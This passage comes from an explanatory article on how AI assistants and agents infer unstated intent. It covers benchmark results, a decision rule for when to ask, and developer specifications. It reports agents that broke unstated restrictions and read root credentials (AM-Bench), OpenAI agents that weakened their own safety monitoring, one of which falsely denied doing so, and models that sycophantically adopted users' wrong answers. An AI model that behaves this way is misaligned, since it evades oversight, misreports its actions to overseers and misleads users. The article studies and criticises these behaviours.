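| GPT-5.4, given only a transcript | 68.3% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 66.1% | 16.0% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 63.4% | 63.4% |

Seed 2.0 Lite was the best at working out what users wanted, but it also found a request in four out of five of the scenes that had none. Gemini 3.7 Flash was worse at working out what users wanted but raised far fewer false alarms. Some of this difference may come from how readily each model assumes that someone is talking to it. That can't explain all the differences between models, since GPT-Realtime-2 did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on both measures. Eleven of the 14 models tested on sound alone raised false alarms in more than half of the scenes without a request.

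Questions, commands and complaints misled the models most. In scenes with these, the false-alarm rate was on average 11.5 points above the same model's overall rate. Scenes that merely mentioned something an assistant can do had below-average rates. The scenes also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. A controlled test would use the same sentence twice, once addressed to the assistant and once to somebody else. The source of the speech also matters. When it came from a recording or from people in the background, even Gemini 3.7 Flash had a false-alarm rate 26 points above its own average.

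On real requests, the pattern reversed. Indirect or descriptive requests scored 7.2 points below the models' averages in scenes with video and 8.2 points below in scenes with sound only. The models seem to rely on the form of the words, so they respond to a question meant for somebody else and overlook a remark meant for them. They also made poor use of context. In scenes with video, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 82.9% of the key points in the spoken request, but only 44.7% of those that depended on the picture, the background sound or the earlier conversation.

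These error rates would probably be lower in an ordinary household, because for scenes meant to depend on context, the researchers rejected any script in which the user's words alone revealed the answer.

In a further experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro replied to scenes with and without a note that stated what the user wanted, or that she wanted nothing. People who compared the replies had no preference in 40% of cases. In the rest, they chose the reply written with the note 85.8% of the time. Like the prompts that named the user's intent in earlier studies, the note gave the model this information, so the model did not have to infer it.

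### A rule for when to ask

An assistant that is unsure what a user means can respond to her literal words, act on its best guess, or ask. Suppose a user tells an assistant that manages her calendar, "Thursday is a disaster." The assistant estimates a 90% chance that she wants it to move her internal meetings. It could simply acknowledge the remark ("Yes, you have seven meetings"), move the meetings, or ask whether to move them.

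The best choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. On an invented scale of harm, moving meetings that the speaker wanted left alone might score 20, giving an unhelpful literal reply 5, and troubling the speaker with a question 1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move the meetings | 0.1 × 20 | 2 |
| Reply literally | 0.9 × 5 | 4.5 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |

The assistant should ask, even though its guess is very probably right. If she could easily undo the changes, so that moving the meetings wrongly meant a loss of only 5, the expected loss from acting would fall to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the assistant should go ahead.

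More generally, let *p* be the probability that the inferred reading is right, *w* the cost of acting on it wrongly and *a* the cost of asking. Acting is better than asking when

(1 − *p*) · *w* < *a*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *a*/*w*

With these penalties, the assistant needs to be more than 95% sure before it acts if the penalty for a mistake is 20, but only 80% sure if it is 5. A literal reply is best only when *p* is below 20%. The assistant can also reduce the penalty for a mistake, for instance by drafting the new schedule for her approval.

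The rule works only if the assistant's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that a mistake is five times as bad as asking a question, and that the assistant is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%. It will act, although acting is on average 1.5 times as bad as asking. Asking is also worse when the assistant has already asked several questions, or when the user is asleep and the work has to wait until morning. The rule also assumes that the user's answer will resolve the ambiguity.

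### When agents ask

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studies what agents do when their instructions leave something out. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder or writing a report from access logs. Each task has a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the restrictions are vague or missing. For instance, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary when the goal is vague, and a request that only names the file when the goal is missing.

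Five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses* (the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows how often the agents asked for information or permission, and how often they succeeded.

| What was unclear | Asked | Completed the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
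| Goal, vague | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, vague | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions, vague | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions, missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents asked most often when they had no goal. In one such run, the agent inspected the policy for the shared folder and wrote, "Please specify the desired permission configuration and required final action." It sensibly changed nothing, although the run counts as incomplete. Many other agents stopped without asking. In 112 runs with a missing goal, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness left the task unfinished and broke no restriction, but it asked a question in only 55 of them.

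When the restrictions were missing, agents usually went ahead without asking. The zero in the last row needs careful interpretation, because Huang and colleagues judged the runs by restrictions that nobody had told the agents about. None of the roughly 2,200 completed runs kept to those restrictions, which suggests that the available tools led agents straight to the forbidden material.

Still, a careful person would have avoided some of these violations without being told. In one task, GLM-5.3 read an account profile and a packet of root credentials, which give full control of a system. When given complete instructions, it had finished the same task three times without opening either.

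The agents therefore asked least where a wrong action could do the most damage, which is the opposite of what they should do under the rule above. They may have misjudged *p* rather than the consequences. An agent that doesn't suspect a restriction will be almost certain that it may proceed, and when *p* is close to 1, acting without asking is the right choice under the rule.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues could only estimate how much answers would have helped. When an agent asked a question during a run, they replaced that run's result with the same system's average on the complete version of the task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2% when restrictions were missing, because so few agents had asked. Both figures hold only if the user supplies everything missing and the agent then works as well as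 if it had known from the start.

How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The larger of the two DeepSeek models asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but 3.0% in another harness, OpenClaw. Testing a model in a single harness therefore provides little evidence of whether it tends to ask.

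### Questions can add wishes too

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026), Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether asking questions helps a model find goals that a user hasn't stated. They generated 500 planning puzzles of five kinds. In each, a person tells a robot only some of her goals, partly because she is wrong about the robot's starting situation. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, she might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's grip, but mention only the first. The model is given the robot's real situation, the situation she imagines and the plan she expects the robot to follow. From these, it has to list all her goals.

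No model asked a question on its own. This is weak evidence of how models usually behave, because the prompt told them to name the goals, and replying with a question would not have followed that instruction.

In a second experiment, the models first had to write questions. Another model, which knew the true goals, played the user and answered the questions. The table compares the results with and without these answers. The final prompt was worded the same way in both cases.

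| Model and puzzle | Exact list of goals, without answers | Exact list, with answers | Added a false goal, without answers | Added a false goal, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| Gemma-4-26B, rovers | 22% | 21% | 22% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, blocks | 19% | 27% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, rovers | 52% | 37% | 5% | 34% |

In this experiment, the answers helped both models with the blocks, and Gemma a great deal, but they made Qwen worse with the rovers. In all four cases, asking made the models more likely to list goals that the person did not have. Across all five kinds of puzzle, the share of Qwen's lists with a false goal rose from 11% to about 36%.

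The simulated user often listed the goals outright, so some of the improvement shows only that a model can copy an answer. It also sometimes made false statements, which could explain some of the added goals. A real person would probably do both less often, but she might give a vague answer or misunderstand the question. Asking then has drawbacks beyond the time it takes, and the simple rule underestimates them.

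### What the developers' own rules say

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should handle such choices. OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment where the instructions give no guidance.

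Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most directly relevant to implied wishes. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, but "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. In the document's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

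This limits what an assistant may do even when *p* in the rule above is high. An assistant that is 95% sure the user will regret the email must still let her send it.

The new *Model Spec* also has a subsection on context, which explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use such evidence without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the request. If a user who once hinted that she avoids dairy asked for a cheese recipe, the hint would not justify ignoring her request.

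Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email supports his point, since almost anyone would agree that the assistant should mention the risk and then do as the user says. A harder case is a user who says "Thursday is a disaster" and then goes into a meeting for three hours.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, presents the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have as a vision for Claude's character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the latest revision may have widened the difference.

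Whether guidance takes the form of rules or a description of good character affects how an assistant might settle a doubtful reading. A tester can check a transcript against a rule such as OpenAI's ban on treating a predicted decision as a real one. A description of character may guide a model better in situations the rules don't cover, but it is harder to tell when the model has departed from it. Neither OpenAI's document nor Anthropic's is evidence of what models do, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the ideals in its document.

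### Agents that read permission into an instruction

In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

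This is arguably a failure of inference. People who give an agent a routine job expect it to leave the monitoring alone, and they don't say so because it seems too obvious. An agent that takes the instruction to permit anything that helps finish the job has misjudged what they meant. The AM-Bench results make this explanation plausible, since agents there broke unstated restrictions in nearly every run and rarely asked first. If it is right, stating the restriction should largely solve the problem, as it did in that benchmark.

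However, an agent can also represent a restriction correctly and ignore it, as Kwon's models often represented a user's wish for recognition and offered feedback anyway. The false denial suggests that this happened, because an agent that believed it had permission would have had little reason to deny what it did. This evidence is not conclusive, since the agent may have lost track of its earlier actions or produced a reassuring report without checking it against them.

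Even an honest misreading would not fully excuse the agents. Suppose an agent was 99% sure that its instructions allowed the change, and that weakening the monitoring without permission would mean a loss of 1,000 on the earlier scale. The expected loss from going ahead would be 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, ten times the loss from asking a question. On those numbers, the agent should still have asked, even if its estimate of what people meant was reasonable.

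OpenAI could gather better evidence by giving the same model the original instructions in a fresh conversation and asking whether they permit any change to the monitoring. If the model reliably answers no, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI could also test whether the agent's hidden states encoded the restriction at the moment of the decision, and whether strengthening that information would have stopped the agent.

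A general rule can also reduce how much an agent has to infer. Mowshowitz reports that the revised *Model Spec*, published later the same month, has a new section requiring models to actively support human oversight and flag any sign that this oversight has been compromised. Under such a rule, an agent should not treat a routine instruction as permission to weaken monitoring, even if the wording seems to allow it.

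### Wanting to hear something doesn't make it true

Some wishes should not decide the reply even when the assistant infers them correctly. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user named a wrong answer. In one example, the model chose helium on its own but switched to hydrogen when the user said she believed the answer was (B), hydrogen.

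The researchers used activation patching to find out when the user's opinion takes effect. They copied the hidden state of the last token from a run without the opinion into a run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, although the model did not settle on an answer until layer 17. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, so that the correct letter changed. Patching then had almost no effect before layer 17, so the information that arrived earlier was specific to the user's opinion.

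In Llama, a few attention heads in the early layers carried this information. When Chen, Ying and colleagues ablated them, the model mostly stopped adopting the user's wrong answers, and its accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion hardly fell. In the other two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the information was spread over more heads. The same heads mattered when the user described her preferred answer without using its words, so they respond to more than a particular letter or phrase. A challenge that names no answer, such as "Are you sure?", worked through different heads.

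All three models are small and were released in 2024, and the study selected questions on which they gave in to the user's belief, so it does not show how often current assistants do so. But it shows that a model can have the right answer available, represent what the user believes, and answer according to that belief instead. A more accurate representation of the user would therefore not correct this error.

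The correct answer is helium even if she wants the model to agree with her. The model may also have inferred the wrong wish. Someone who asks a question and adds what she thinks the answer is may well want to know if she is wrong, and this is probably true of many users.

The decision rule can go wrong in the same way if the only harm it counts is the user's displeasure. Agreeing with her would then seem almost harmless, because she is unlikely to complain about a mistake she doesn't notice. The rule also has to count any harm that results when she relies on the reply.

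What a user wants can properly determine a reply's tone, its length and which true things it mentions. The woman who is proud of her birdhouse may not want to hear about its uneven joints, and an assistant can reasonably leave them out. The steering that made Kwon's models withhold criticism from people who had asked for it went too far even by this standard. If the woman asks whether the varnish is safe for birds and it isn't, the assistant has to tell her, though her pride is a reason to do so gently.
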